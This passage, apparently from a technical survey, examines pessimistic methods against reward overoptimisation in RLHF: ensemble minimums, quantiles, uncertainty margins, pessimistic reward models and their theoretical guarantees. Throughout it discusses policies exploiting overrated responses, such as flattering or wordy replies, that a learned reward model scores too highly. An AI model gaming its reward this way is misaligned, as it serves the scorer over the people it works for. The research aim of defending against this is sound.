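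Lower quantiles are less sensitive to a single bad value. The true reward has a probability $\alpha$ of falling below the $\alpha$-quantile, $q_\alpha$. A developer who optimises the 10 per cent quantile therefore scores each response by the reward it has a 90 per cent chance of exceeding. Hahami and colleagues describe work by Dorka (2024) that learns a distribution of rewards for each response and optimises its lower quantiles.

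A quantile doesn't show how bad the values below it are. If a response has a 5 per cent chance of a reward of −10 and otherwise has a reward of 1, its 10 per cent quantile is 1, the same as if the reward were always 1. The average of the worst 10 per cent of cases, known as conditional value at risk, is −4.5. With an ensemble of five equally weighted models, the average of the worst 20 per cent of scores is the minimum.

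These measures can apply to randomness in the outcome as well as to uncertainty about the reward. Nauman and Cygan (2023) point out in *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents* that much of the reinforcement-learning research on worst-case averages concerns randomness, whereas disagreement between critics reflects estimation error. The distinction matters for a reward model because a low quantile of the scores that different raters might give a response is not a low estimate of its average reward.

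For normal beliefs, all these rules except the variance penalty subtract a fixed number of spreads:

| Rule | Formula | Setting | Steady | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Average | $m$ | none | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Lower confidence bound | $m - k\,s$ | $k = 1$ | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Variance penalty | $m - \lambda\,s^2$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Ensemble minimum | $\min_i R_i$ | five models, average result | 0.77 | 0.14 |
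| Lower quantile | $q_\alpha$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Average of the worst cases | $\mathbb{E}[r \mid r \le q_\alpha]$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.65 | −0.45 |

Every pessimistic rule in the table picks the steady response, so that choice alone doesn't show which rule was used. Hahami and colleagues show that the average, the variance penalty for normally distributed beliefs and the ensemble minimum are cases of a single "entropic" formula.

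### Scoring a response below its worst outcome

Rules that subtract a measure of spread can reject a response that could never turn out worse than the alternative. Suppose a response has a 10 per cent chance of a true reward of 10 and otherwise has a reward of 0. Its mean is 1 and its variance is $0.1 \times 9^2 + 0.9 \times 1^2 = 9$. Subtracting the variance with $\lambda = 0.5$ gives a score of $1 - 4.5 = -3.5$, so the rule prefers a response with a certain reward of 0. A lower confidence bound with $k = 1$ subtracts the standard deviation and also wrongly prefers the certain 0, since the uncertain response scores $1 - 3 = -2$.

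The mistake occurs because variance includes deviations above the mean as well as below it. Raising the possible reward from 10 to 20 makes the response more attractive, but it also raises the variance to 36 and lowers the variance-penalised score to −16.

The same thing can happen in an ensemble. If nine models score a response 0 and one scores it 10, the variance-penalised score is again −3.5. Hahami and colleagues point out that this rule can fall below the lowest score in the ensemble, which no weighting of the models could justify. A developer could reasonably distrust a single high score, since optimisation tends to find errors of that kind, but ignoring that score altogether would only lower the result to 0. Going below 0 makes sense only if the true reward could be lower than every model's estimate, and the developer could include that possibility directly in their beliefs about the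 reward.

The ensemble minimum, the lower quantile and the average of the worst cases don't have this defect. If one response is at least as good as another under every plausible reward function, none of these rules can rank it lower. But they lose information about good outcomes. With $\alpha = 0.1$, they give the response with a chance of 10 the same score as the certain 0, and would rank it below a certain 0.01.

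How often the defect matters in practice depends on the shape of the belief distributions. It can't arise between two normal distributions with different spreads, because the wider one always has some chance of a worse result. It's most likely when a few models give very high scores and the rest give the same low score.

### Penalising each output or the whole policy

All the rules so far give every output its own pessimistic score. A developer can instead judge a whole policy by its average reward under the least favourable reward function. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of reward functions that the developer considers plausible. For any policy $\pi$,

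$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\Big[\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} r(x,y)\Big] \;\le\; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

The left side scores each output with whichever reward function gives it the lowest score, while the right side has to use the same function for every output. A function that gives one output a low score may give another a high one.

Suppose there are two plausible reward functions and three possible responses to a prompt. Response A is worth 2 under the first function and 0 under the second, response B is worth 0 under the first and 2 under the second, and response C is worth 0.5 under both. If the rule takes the worst case for each response separately, A and B both score 0 and C wins. But a policy that gives A half the time and B half the time has an average reward of 1 under either function, so it wins if the rule takes the worst case for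 the whole policy.

The same reasoning applies across prompts, even if the policy gives only one response to each. Suppose a policy answers 100 prompts, and the reward of each answer has a spread of 1. Subtracting one spread from the reward of every answer lowers the average by 1 point. If the errors are independent, the spread of the average is only 0.1, so subtracting one spread from the average lowers it by 0.1 points. If all the errors have one cause, such as a reward model that scores long answers too highly, they don't cancel, and subtracting one spread from the average also lowers it by 1 point.

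*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) applies a policy-level margin to language models. The method uses the reward model's embedding of each response, $e(x,y)$, which is the list of numbers the network computes just before the final score. The score is a weighted sum of these numbers, $\hat\phi^\top e(x,y)$, where $\hat\phi$ contains the fitted weights. The method treats a reward function as plausible if its weights lie within a certain distance of $\hat\phi$.

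Their distance depends on the matrix $M = cI + \sum e\,e^\top$, where the sum covers the responses in the training comparisons, $I$ is the identity matrix and $c$ is a small constant. The more training responses vary along a direction, the less room the weights have to change along it. If $b$ is the maximum distance and $\|v\| = \sqrt{v^\top M^{-1} v}$, the margins are

$$\text{output by output: } b\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\|e(x,y)\|, \qquad \text{whole policy: } b\,\big\|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e(x,y)]\big\|.$$

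The average of a set of vectors can't be longer than their average length, so the policy-level margin is never larger than the average of the individual margins. For example, two vectors of equal length that point in opposite directions average to zero.

Zhang and colleagues then subtract the reward of a set of reference responses inside the worst case. If $g$ is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses, the pessimistic score, leaving aside the KL penalty, is

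$$\hat\phi^\top g - b\,\|g\|.$$

This rule is provably less conservative than penalising each sample for its uncertainty. When the policy's average embedding matches that of the reference responses, $g$ is zero and nothing is deducted. The margin therefore works partly like a penalty for moving away from the reference responses, but it stays small in directions that the training data cover well.

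A policy-level margin can't always be turned into a fixed deduction for each response. In Zhang and colleagues' rule, the deduction for one response depends on the other responses the policy gives, so it must be recalculated as training changes the policy. The deduction can be negative if errors on that response tend to offset errors on others.

The smaller margin is an advantage only if the errors cancel. If the set of plausible reward functions treats errors on two kinds of response as unrelated when both come from the same flaw in the training data, a policy that mixes the two will look safer than it is. Penalising each output separately gives up some good policies but depends less on knowing how the errors are related.

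### Margins on differences between rewards

A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, but it can change which response a pessimistic rule chooses. Suppose one model scores the steady response 1.0 and the uncertain response 1.8, and a second model scores them 1.0 and 0.8. The averages are 1.0 and 1.3, as before, and the minimums are 1.0 and 0.8, so the minimum rule chooses the steady response. Adding 5 to both of the second model's scores doesn't change its predictions about which response people prefer, but it changes the minimums to 1.0 and 1.8, so the rule chooses the uncertain response.

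Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the minimum and median scores are meaningless if the models' scores for a prompt are shifted by different constants. To give the models roughly the same zero point, they add a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. Models trained on ratings of single responses don't need this correction.

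Another solution is to subtract each model's score for a reference response before combining the scores. The constant cancels because it appears in both. If the rewards of two responses have spreads $s_1$ and $s_2$ and covariance $c_{12}$, which measures how far their errors move together, the spread of their difference is

$$\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2c_{12}}.$$

A shared offset increases both spreads and the covariance, so it cancels out of this formula. In the ten-model test by Banerjee and colleagues, for example, a margin of one spread on reasoning prompts would have been about 2.2 points for a single score but 0.3 points for the gap between two responses' scores.

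A margin on differences requires a baseline, and it favours that baseline. If the errors in the main example are independent, the uncertain response's reward exceeds the steady one's by 0.3 on average, with a spread of 1.02. With the steady response as the baseline, the uncertain one scores $0.3 - 1.02 = -0.72$. With the uncertain response as the baseline, the steady one scores $-0.3 - 1.02 = -1.32$. Both scores are negative, so the system keeps the baseline in each case. A developer who uses such a margin therefore has to choose which response is the safe default.

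Subtracting a margin from each response's reward before comparing them differs from subtracting a margin from the difference in rewards. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) derives a lower confidence bound for training directly on comparisons. Its training objective includes only the preferred response's uncertainty minus the rejected response's. If both responses are equally uncertain, the penalties cancel, even though the difference between their rewards may be very uncertain.

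To avoid this, Houliston and colleagues multiply each reward by $e^{-u/\tau}$, where $u$ is its uncertainty and $\tau$ controls the strength of the effect. With $\tau = 1$ and the spread as the measure of uncertainty, the steady response scores 0.82 and the uncertain one 0.48. But this rule moves rewards towards zero, so it raises negative ones. A reward of −2.0 with an uncertainty of 1 becomes about −0.74. In this respect the rule is more like belief correction than a deduction, and its effect depends on where zero is on the reward scale.

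### Building the margin into the reward model

A developer can also train a reward model to give low scores to outputs that optimisation would otherwise exploit. No separate estimate of the spread is necessary. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, look for the reward model that solves

$$\min_{r}\;\Big\{\max_{\pi}\big[V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big] + w\,L(r)\Big\}.$$

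Here $V_r(\pi)$ is the policy's average score under reward model $r$, $L(r)$ measures how badly $r$ predicts the training comparisons, and $w$ is the weight on those predictions. The maximum covers policies that use best-of-n selection.

Training starts with an ordinary reward model. For each prompt in a batch, the system generates several responses and picks the one the current reward model scores highest. It then adjusts the reward model to reduce that response's lead over the reference policy, while keeping the model's predictions about the comparisons accurate. After many repetitions, a response keeps a high score only if lowering that score would make the model noticeably worse at predicting people's choices. A smaller $w$ makes the model more pessimistic.

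Suppose best-of-n always has both the steady and the uncertain response to choose from, and the reference policy's average score is zero. The original reward model scores them 1.0 and 1.3. Lowering the uncertain response's score to 0.9 would increase the prediction loss by 0.02 and reduce the highest score by 0.3, from 1.3 to 1.0. With $w = 10$, the weighted increase in loss is 0.2, which is less than 0.3, so training lowers the score, but with $w = 20$ the increase is 0.4 and the original scores stay. If the comparisons strongly supported the uncertain response, lowering its score would increase the loss much more, and the response would keep its score even with a small $w$.

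Subtracting the reference policy's score is essential here. Otherwise, training could reduce $V_r(\pi)$ by lowering every score by the same amount, which would not change any prediction about preferences.

Xu and colleagues argue that a policy can maximise the finished reward model with no reference penalty or other deduction. Such a policy would look like an ordinary maximiser, because the caution is already in the scores. However, training directly tests only the responses that best-of-n selection finds, so a stronger optimiser might find overrated responses that training did not correct.

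### Estimating the spread

How well the other rules work depends on how well they estimate uncertainty. An ensemble estimates it from disagreement among its models, which depends on how their training differs. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, five reward models start from the same pretrained language model and train on the same data. They differ only in the initial values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data.

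Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each. On familiar data, the reward models' accuracy varied by only about a percentage point. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models also rated an output more favourably when the model that chose it came from their own pretraining run. An ensemble built from a single pretrained model is therefore likely to underestimate the spread in reward estimates.

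Using a different pretraining run for each model in an ensemble doesn't remove errors that all the models learn from the same data. Eisenstein and colleagues give an example in which every model gave a positive score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the question.

Small ensembles also measure variance imprecisely. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members and normally distributed scores, the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71 per cent. When optimisation searches thousands of candidates, those with the highest pessimistic scores will tend to have spreads that are too small by chance, as well as averages that are too high.

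Estimates based on the last layer need only one reward model. Zhang and colleagues use $b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}$ as the uncertainty of a response with embedding $e$. Suppose embeddings have two features, $c = 1$, and the training data contain 100 responses with only the first feature and one response with only the second. The uncertainty is then $b/\sqrt{101} \approx 0.10\,b$ for a response with only the first feature and $b/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71\,b$ for a response with only the second.

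A Bayesian last layer uses a similar calculation. It treats the final weights as uncertain and gives each response a normal distribution of possible rewards. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the weights given the data, the variance of a response's reward is $e^\top \Sigma\, e$. Hahami and colleagues recommend this approach partly because its normal distributions suit the variance penalty.

In a test with a 13-billion-parameter model as the gold standard, Zhang and colleagues found that their measure rose as the gap between the learned and gold rewards grew, whereas the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models didn't rise steadily on the summarisation task. However, the theory behind the measure assumes an infinitely wide network, and the error bound includes a constant that the measure leaves out. The measure is therefore more useful for ranking responses by uncertainty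 than for stating how wrong a score could be.

Last-layer methods also treat the embedding as given. If an honest answer and a flattering one have nearly the same embedding, they will get nearly the same score and the same uncertainty. Eisenstein and colleagues make the related criticism that uncertainty sets calculated this way account for the limited number of comparisons but not for flaws in what the model learned during pretraining. Zhang and colleagues' formula has another gap, because $M$ counts the responses in each pair separately. If both responses in every pair are polite, politeness looks well covered, although the comparisons provide no information about how much politeness should affect the score.

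A different approach is to measure how unfamiliar a response is. *From Curiosity to Caution* trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the language model. The system uses the squared prediction error as its measure of uncertainty, multiplies it by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward. Training the small network requires no human judgements. The paper also tested a random network's features as the prediction target, but these worked less well at every weight tested. In one setting, with 512 candidate responses to each school mathematics problem, accuracy was 81.0 per cent with the reward model's features and 74.9 per cent with the random ones.

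Prediction error isn't a standard deviation of the reward, so the weight on it has to convert it into units of reward. The resulting deduction may be too large for an unusual but excellent proof, which can have a large prediction error, and too small for a familiar-looking answer that the reward model has always overrated. Because the small network learns from the language model's own typical responses, the deduction also discourages departures from that model, much as a reference penalty does. According to *From Curiosity to Caution*, however, a limit on the whole distribution treats all unusual responses alike, while a deduction for each response can depend on features that the reward model uses.

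## What pessimism guarantees and what it assumes

Subtracting a margin from estimated rewards can lower the ranking of doubtful responses. If the margins cover the errors in the estimates, it also limits how much reward a system can lose by choosing the wrong response. The proof is short, and most of the disagreement about pessimism concerns the proof's assumptions.

### The factor of two

Suppose a system chooses one response from a list. Response $i$ has a true reward $r_i$, an estimate $m_i$ and a margin $b_i$, and no estimate is wrong by more than its margin. Let $*$ be the response with the highest true reward. A pessimistic rule picks $p$, the response with the highest lower bound, $m_p - b_p$. Then

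$$r_* - r_p \;\le\; r_* - (m_p - b_p) \;\le\; r_* - (m_* - b_*) \;\le\; 2b_*.$$

The first step holds because a response's true reward is at least its lower bound. The second holds because the rule picks the response with the highest lower bound. The third holds because the best response's estimate is at most $b_*$ below its true reward, and the deduction lowers it by another $b_*$. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give this proof in a footnote and describe the result as folklore.

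A greedy rule picks $g$, the response with the highest estimate. The same assumption gives

$$r_* - r_g \;\le\; (m_* + b_*) - (m_g - b_g) \;\le\; b_* + b_g.$$

The greedy rule's bound includes the margin of the response it picked, which may be very large. Suppose the best response's reward is known to within 0.1 points, but the list also contains an untested response with a margin of 10. The pessimistic rule loses at most 0.2 points, while the greedy rule could lose up to 10.1. As the optimizer's curse implies, noisy estimates are also more likely to rank highest by chance, so a greedy rule tends to pick responses with wide margins.

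The pessimistic guarantee applies to every response on the list, not only the best one. The same steps show that $r_c - r_p \le 2b_c$ for any response $c$. Suppose the best response has a margin of 3 and another response is only 0.2 points worse, with a margin of 0.1. The guarantee for the best response limits the loss to $2 \times 3 = 6$ points, but the guarantee for the other response limits it to $0.2 + 2 \times 0.1 = 0.4$ points.

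Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, point out that underestimates do little harm as long as one good response isn't underestimated, whereas a single large overestimate can lead to a bad choice. They also consider subtracting only a fraction $\alpha$ of each margin. In the one-step case, the loss is then at most $(1+\alpha)\,b_* + (1-\alpha)\,b_c$, where $c$ is now the chosen response. They say the best $\alpha$ generally lies between 0 and 1, but their bound doesn't show this, because it uses the largest margin anywhere in place of $b_c$, so raising $\alpha$ to 1 never makes the bound worse. The case for partial pessimism therefore has to rest on typical performance rather than on this guarantee.

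### Tasks with several steps

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the guarantee to sequences of actions. They study offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and can't collect more. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. For every situation and action, it estimates the reward still to come, subtracts a margin and then chooses the action with the highest result. If the margins cover the estimation errors everywhere, the loss is at most

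$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

where $\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)$ is the margin for action $a_h$ in situation $s_h$ at step $h$, and the average is over the situations and actions that the best policy $\pi^*$ would encounter. With ten steps and a margin of 0.05 at each, the loss is at most 1 point. Margins elsewhere don't enter the formula, however wide they are.

The proof separates two sources of loss. The first is error along the best policy's path, which is large when the data contain little information about that path. No method can remove this error, because the data lack the information needed. The second is error along the learned policy's path. The same data produce both the estimates and the policy, so the policy favours actions whose estimates happen to be too high. Jin and colleagues call this effect spurious correlation, and pessimism removes it from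 the bound.

For tasks in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on $d$ known features, the guarantee is optimal up to factors that depend on $d$ and the number of steps. If the records cover the best policy's path well, the bound shrinks as one over the square root of the number of recorded runs, ignoring logarithmic factors, so four times as many runs roughly halve it. The bound also grows with the square of the number of steps, so the guarantee weakens quickly as tasks get longer.

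### Learning from comparisons

Reward models learn from comparisons rather than observed rewards. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves a version of the guarantee for this case. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$, and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Its method fits the weights by maximum likelihood and, like that of Zhang and colleagues, judges each whole policy by the plausible weights least favourable to it.

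How far the plausible weights can lie from the fitted ones depends on the matrix

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\phi(x_i,y_{i1}) - \phi(x_i,y_{i2})\big)\big(\phi(x_i,y_{i1}) - \phi(x_i,y_{i2})\big)^\top,$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Because $S$ uses differences, a feature that both responses in every pair share equally adds nothing to it, and the margin there stays wide. Zhang and colleagues' formula lacks this safeguard.

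Zhu and colleagues also subtract a reference vector from the features, and suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. In their example, two responses have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Comparing them gives information about the weight of the second feature but not the first, so the margin on the difference between their rewards is finite, while the margin on either reward alone could be unlimited.

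When $S$ is invertible, the pessimistic policy's loss is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$\frac{c}{\gamma}\,\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\Big\| S^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))] - v\big)\Big\|,$$

where $v$ is the reference vector and $c$ is a constant. The last factor measures coverage. It is small when the comparisons vary in the direction that separates the best policy's responses from the reference. The factor $1/\gamma$ equals $2 + e^{R} + e^{-R}$, where $R$ is the largest reward the theory allows. It is about 22 for $R = 3$ and about 405 for $R = 6$, because people's choices carry little information about large differences in reward.

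A greedy policy based on the maximum-likelihood scores has no such guarantee. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which the greedy policy's average loss is at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Maximum-likelihood estimates normally approach the true rewards as comparisons accumulate, so the greedy policy can fail at every sample size only if some comparisons remain scarce or absent however large the data set grows.

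*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a simpler example. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of the first with the second and one of the first with the third. The third response wins its comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, the maximum-likelihood fit puts its reward infinitely far above the first's, and a greedy policy picks it. A valid margin for a pair compared only once would be wide enough to keep the first response ranked highest.

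The same paper proposes a remedy that uses no explicit margin. During training, the system gradually replaces each recorded choice with the reward model's predicted probability. Pairs compared many times still move the scores towards the recorded choices, while a pair compared only once barely moves them. The method works more by correcting the reward estimates than by deducting from them.

Belief correction alone doesn't always give the same answer as pessimism in this example. Suppose the three rewards have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1, and the 1,000 comparisons fix the first response's lead over the second at 1. After the third response wins its single comparison, its posterior mean reward is about 0.2 higher than the first response's. Choosing the third response is right on average over problems drawn from that prior, but wrong in this problem. A pessimistic rule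 gives up some of that average performance to guard against the bad case.

### When optimism does just as well

These theorems favour problems in which the data cover the best response. Xiao and colleagues show what happens without that restriction. They consider $k$ options with directly observed, noisy rewards and a fixed number of observations $n_i$ of each. Every rule they study picks the option with the highest value of

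$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{a}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the option's average observed reward. A negative $a$ makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it greedy, and a positive $a$ makes it optimistic, so that it prefers options with few observations.

A rule's worst case is its largest expected loss on any problem with the same observation counts. No rule can reduce this loss below a constant times $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the smallest count. If $a$ isn't too far from zero, all the rules come within a logarithmic factor of that limit, which makes them nearly minimax optimal. The worst case therefore gives no reason to prefer pessimism.

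This is because the least-observed option might be excellent or terrible and the data don't show which, so either avoiding it or choosing it could be a mistake. Take the steady and uncertain responses from earlier, with averages of 1.0 and 1.3, and give each a margin of two spreads. The steady response's reward then lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and the uncertain one's between −0.7 and 3.3. A pessimistic rule picks the steady response and can lose up to 2.7 points compared with the other response, while a greedy rule picks the uncertain one and can lose up to 2.1. With two options, the one with the higher average always has the smaller maximum loss. Pessimism gives a higher minimum reward, 0.6 instead of −0.7.

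Xiao and colleagues also show that, even with only two options, no rule, pessimism included, comes within a constant factor of the best achievable loss on every problem. A rule that suits one problem can, on another, have a loss arbitrarily many times larger than that of a better-suited rule. In their simulations with 100 options, pessimism did best when the data contained many observations of a good option, while optimism did best when the good options had few observations and the rest had many.

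This is consistent with the result for comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that pessimism is optimal up to a constant among problems where the data cover the best response to a given degree. Xiao's worst case includes problems where the best option has the fewest observations. The disagreement is therefore about which problems a developer should worry about.

### Reasons to favour well-covered problems

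One argument for concentrating on well-covered problems is that pessimism needs only one good option with many observations, while optimism needs every worse option to have many. Xiao and colleagues compare the two rules' loss bounds when a random subset of $m$ out of $k$ options has unlimited observations and the others have one each. The pessimistic bound is lower with probability at least $1 - 1/\binom{k}{m}$. That is only one half for two options, but more than 99 per cent for ten options with five well observed. In their simulations, which measured actual performance, pessimism also won more often as the number of options grew.

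However, the random subset is an assumption. If a data set contained mostly bad responses because its creators were looking for failures, optimism could work better. Data for training language models are usually closer to the case that favours pessimism, since competent models write many of the responses that people compare. Such data cover some acceptable responses well, though they may not cover the best possible ones.

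Another defence, from Xiao and colleagues, divides the loss on each problem by how hard it would be to estimate the best option's value, even for someone who already knew which option was best. A large loss then counts for less when the data contain little information about that option. By this standard, pessimism is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the greedy and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily worse. But the weighting is close to circular, because the difficulty of estimating the best option's value is roughly its margin, and the basic guarantee already limits the loss to twice that margin. The result shows where pessimism works well, but not that those are the problems that matter.

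Buckman and colleagues give a stronger reason, arguing that most real tasks have a huge number of bad policies and few good ones, and that the data leave most policies' values uncertain. A greedy search will probably overrate some uncertain policies and pick one of them, which will probably be bad. But this is again a claim about probabilities, which a developer could put into the prior instead of adding a margin. It therefore supports a margin only where nobody can write that prior down with any confidence.

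Some economists instead justify pessimism by appealing to preferences. If a person's choices satisfy certain axioms, including one that expresses a dislike of uncertain probabilities, they act as if maximising the worst case over a set of beliefs. This shows that pessimism can be consistent, but a developer who doesn't share the dislike has no reason to accept that axiom.

### Margins must cover the whole search

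The factor-of-two proof needs the margins to hold for all candidates at once. A margin that covers 95 per cent of errors is not enough for a large search, because among a thousand candidates about fifty will have errors outside it, and optimisation tends to find the overrated ones. If the errors are independent and normal, a 95 per cent chance that every margin holds requires the following widths:

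| Candidates | Width of margin, in spreads |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.96 |
| 16 | 2.95 |
| 1,000 | 4.05 |
| 60,000 | 4.92 |

If each margin were only one spread, all 16 would hold about 0.2 per cent of the time. Deducting that much may still improve average results, but this guarantee doesn't explain why.

Widening the margins can change which response is chosen even if the leading responses stay the same. Suppose the steady response competes with one that has an average of 4.0 and a spread of 1.0. With a margin of 1.96 spreads, their lower bounds are 0.61 and 2.04, so the new response is chosen. With a margin of 4.05 spreads, the bounds are 0.19 and −0.05, so the steady one is chosen. The developer has given up 3 expected points only because the search included more candidates. But if all candidates have the same spread, the margin doesn't affect the ranking.

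A margin on the reward model's weights does not have to widen as the number of candidate responses grows. If the true weights are among the plausible ones, the lower bound holds for every response, including those an optimiser finds later. The width depends instead on the number of features, $d$. In the bound for comparisons, it grows with $\sqrt{d + \log(1/\delta)}$, where $\delta$ is the failure probability. For 4,096 features and a failure probability of 5 per cent, this is about 64, before the constants. Margins that wide would rule out almost any response unlike the data, so developers normally choose a much smaller multiplier by experiment and lose the formal guarantee.

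### Errors the margins miss

If the chosen response's true reward is $q$ points below its supposed lower bound, the loss can reach $2b_* + q$. An error outside the margin brings back the problem with the greedy rule, because $q$ depends on the response the optimiser found. Suppose five reward models all overrate a flattering response by about 3 points but differ from one another by only 0.1. Their disagreement gives a margin of about 0.1, which leaves about 2.9 points of error uncovered.

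In the linear theory, more data can make such errors harder to notice, because the estimated uncertainty can fall without the reward estimate becoming more accurate. This can happen when no weighting of the features gives the true reward, or when raters systematically prefer something other than the intended standard. In either case, the plausible set can shrink around the wrong weights as comparisons accumulate.

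### Poor coverage of the best response

Pessimism can also satisfy its guarantee and still perform badly. If the best response has a margin of 5, the guarantee allows a loss of 10 points, and the system may keep choosing a mediocre response whose margin is small. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) presents a conservative method that aims, in certain settings, to find approximately the best policy among the situations and actions that the data explored. The method is not guaranteed to find better policies outside that region.

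A common measure of coverage compares the policy a developer hopes to match with the distribution that produced the data:

$$C^* = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)}\Big].$$

If the best policy always gives a response that makes up 1 per cent of the data, $C^*$ is 100. Bounds for methods without pessimism typically depend on the largest value of this coefficient for any policy. If some response makes up only one in a million of the responses in the data, that value is at least a million, even if the response is terrible and the best policy never gives it. When bounds grow with the square root of the coefficient, a coefficient of 100 multiplies the bound on the loss by 10, and a coefficient of a million multiplies it by 1,000.

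This is a problem when improving a language model, because the responses that optimisation should find are better than most of the data and therefore often rare in it. So $C^*$ is largest when there is most to gain.

A penalty for moving away from the data also protects against poorly covered responses. Buckman and colleagues show that such penalties are a special case of pessimism with a very crude measure of uncertainty. An uncertainty margin shrinks as data accumulate, but a fixed penalty for departing from the policy that produced the data does not. A method that uses the fixed penalty may therefore never reach the best policy, even with unlimited data.

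Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use a more selective penalty. It measures how far a response lies from the starting model's typical responses in a compressed set of features learned by the reward model. They argue that this penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in that feature space. The equivalence supports the form of the penalty, but distance can miss an overrated response that looks typical, as can other measures of unfamiliarity.

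### Guarantees without the data distribution

Theorists have recently tried to obtain these guarantees with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Two earlier pessimistic versions of DPO have bounds that depend on $C^*$ and not on coverage of every policy. But they assume that the developer knows the distribution that produced the responses, or has another policy that the data cover well. Barla and colleagues note that this assumption often fails in practice. For example, the widely used UltraFeedback data set contains responses from several models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public.

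Their method, PEPO, removes this assumption. It divides the comparisons into $L$ separate parts and trains one policy on each, using a version of DPO that is slightly more cautious when comparisons are few. It then gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any policy assigns it, after adjusting for each policy's arbitrary zero point. To produce an answer, the system draws a response from one policy and accepts it more often when the others also assign it a high probability. It may need many attempts if the policies disagree strongly about a prompt.

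Separate data make the policies' sampling errors independent, so if each policy had a 25 per cent chance of not overrating a response, the chance that all $L$ overrate it would be $0.75^L$. With enough policies, the minimum is a valid lower estimate for every response at once. But each extra policy leaves less data for the others, so in theory the best ensemble is the smallest one that makes the lower estimates reliable.

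For $N$ comparisons, Barla and colleagues prove that the loss, measured with the reference penalty included, is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*\, e^{R_{\max}}\, |\mathcal{X}|\,|\mathcal{A}|^2 \log(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors and powers of $R_{\max}$. Here $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possible prompts, $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of possible responses and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. The developer doesn't need to know $C^*$ either. The earlier methods need that knowledge for their best rates, and without it their bounds grow faster with $C^*$. In return, PEPO's bound grows faster with the number of responses. When the reference penalty is strong, a second bound applies that shrinks with $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt{N}$, though it requires a stricter form of coverage.

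The theorem still requires the Bradley-Terry formula to be correct and the data to cover the policy that PEPO is meant to match. It also treats prompts and responses as entries in a finite table, with nothing learned about one entry from another, which is far from how language models work. It requires an ensemble of $L = \lceil 3.5 \log(|\mathcal{X}||\mathcal{A}|^2/\delta) \rceil$ policies, which is 55 for 1,000 prompts, 16 possible responses and a failure probability of 5 per cent. The number rises to more than 7,000 if the possible responses are all sequences of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. But the language models that Barla and colleagues trained did well with ensembles of two or three.

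The earlier methods apply to general classes of policies but, unlike PEPO, require knowledge of the data. Barla and colleagues identify the main open problem as finding a DPO-like method that applies to general classes of policies without requiring that knowledge.

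## What experiments with pessimistic optimisation found

In most published experiments, pessimistic methods produce better outputs than plain maximisation of a learned reward. The improvement may come from the deduction for uncertainty, but it may also come from averaging several reward models, which makes the scores more accurate, or from keeping the policy close to its starting point, as a reference penalty would. Few experiments rule out both of these other explanations.

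### Ensembles and shared errors

Early experiments with language models used ensembles. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. In some runs it reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate unreliable raters. In best-of-n selection, the ensemble minimum and the variance penalty almost eliminated overoptimisation and improved the result by up to 70 per cent over a single reward model. With PPO they reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small reference penalty prevented it without reducing performance.

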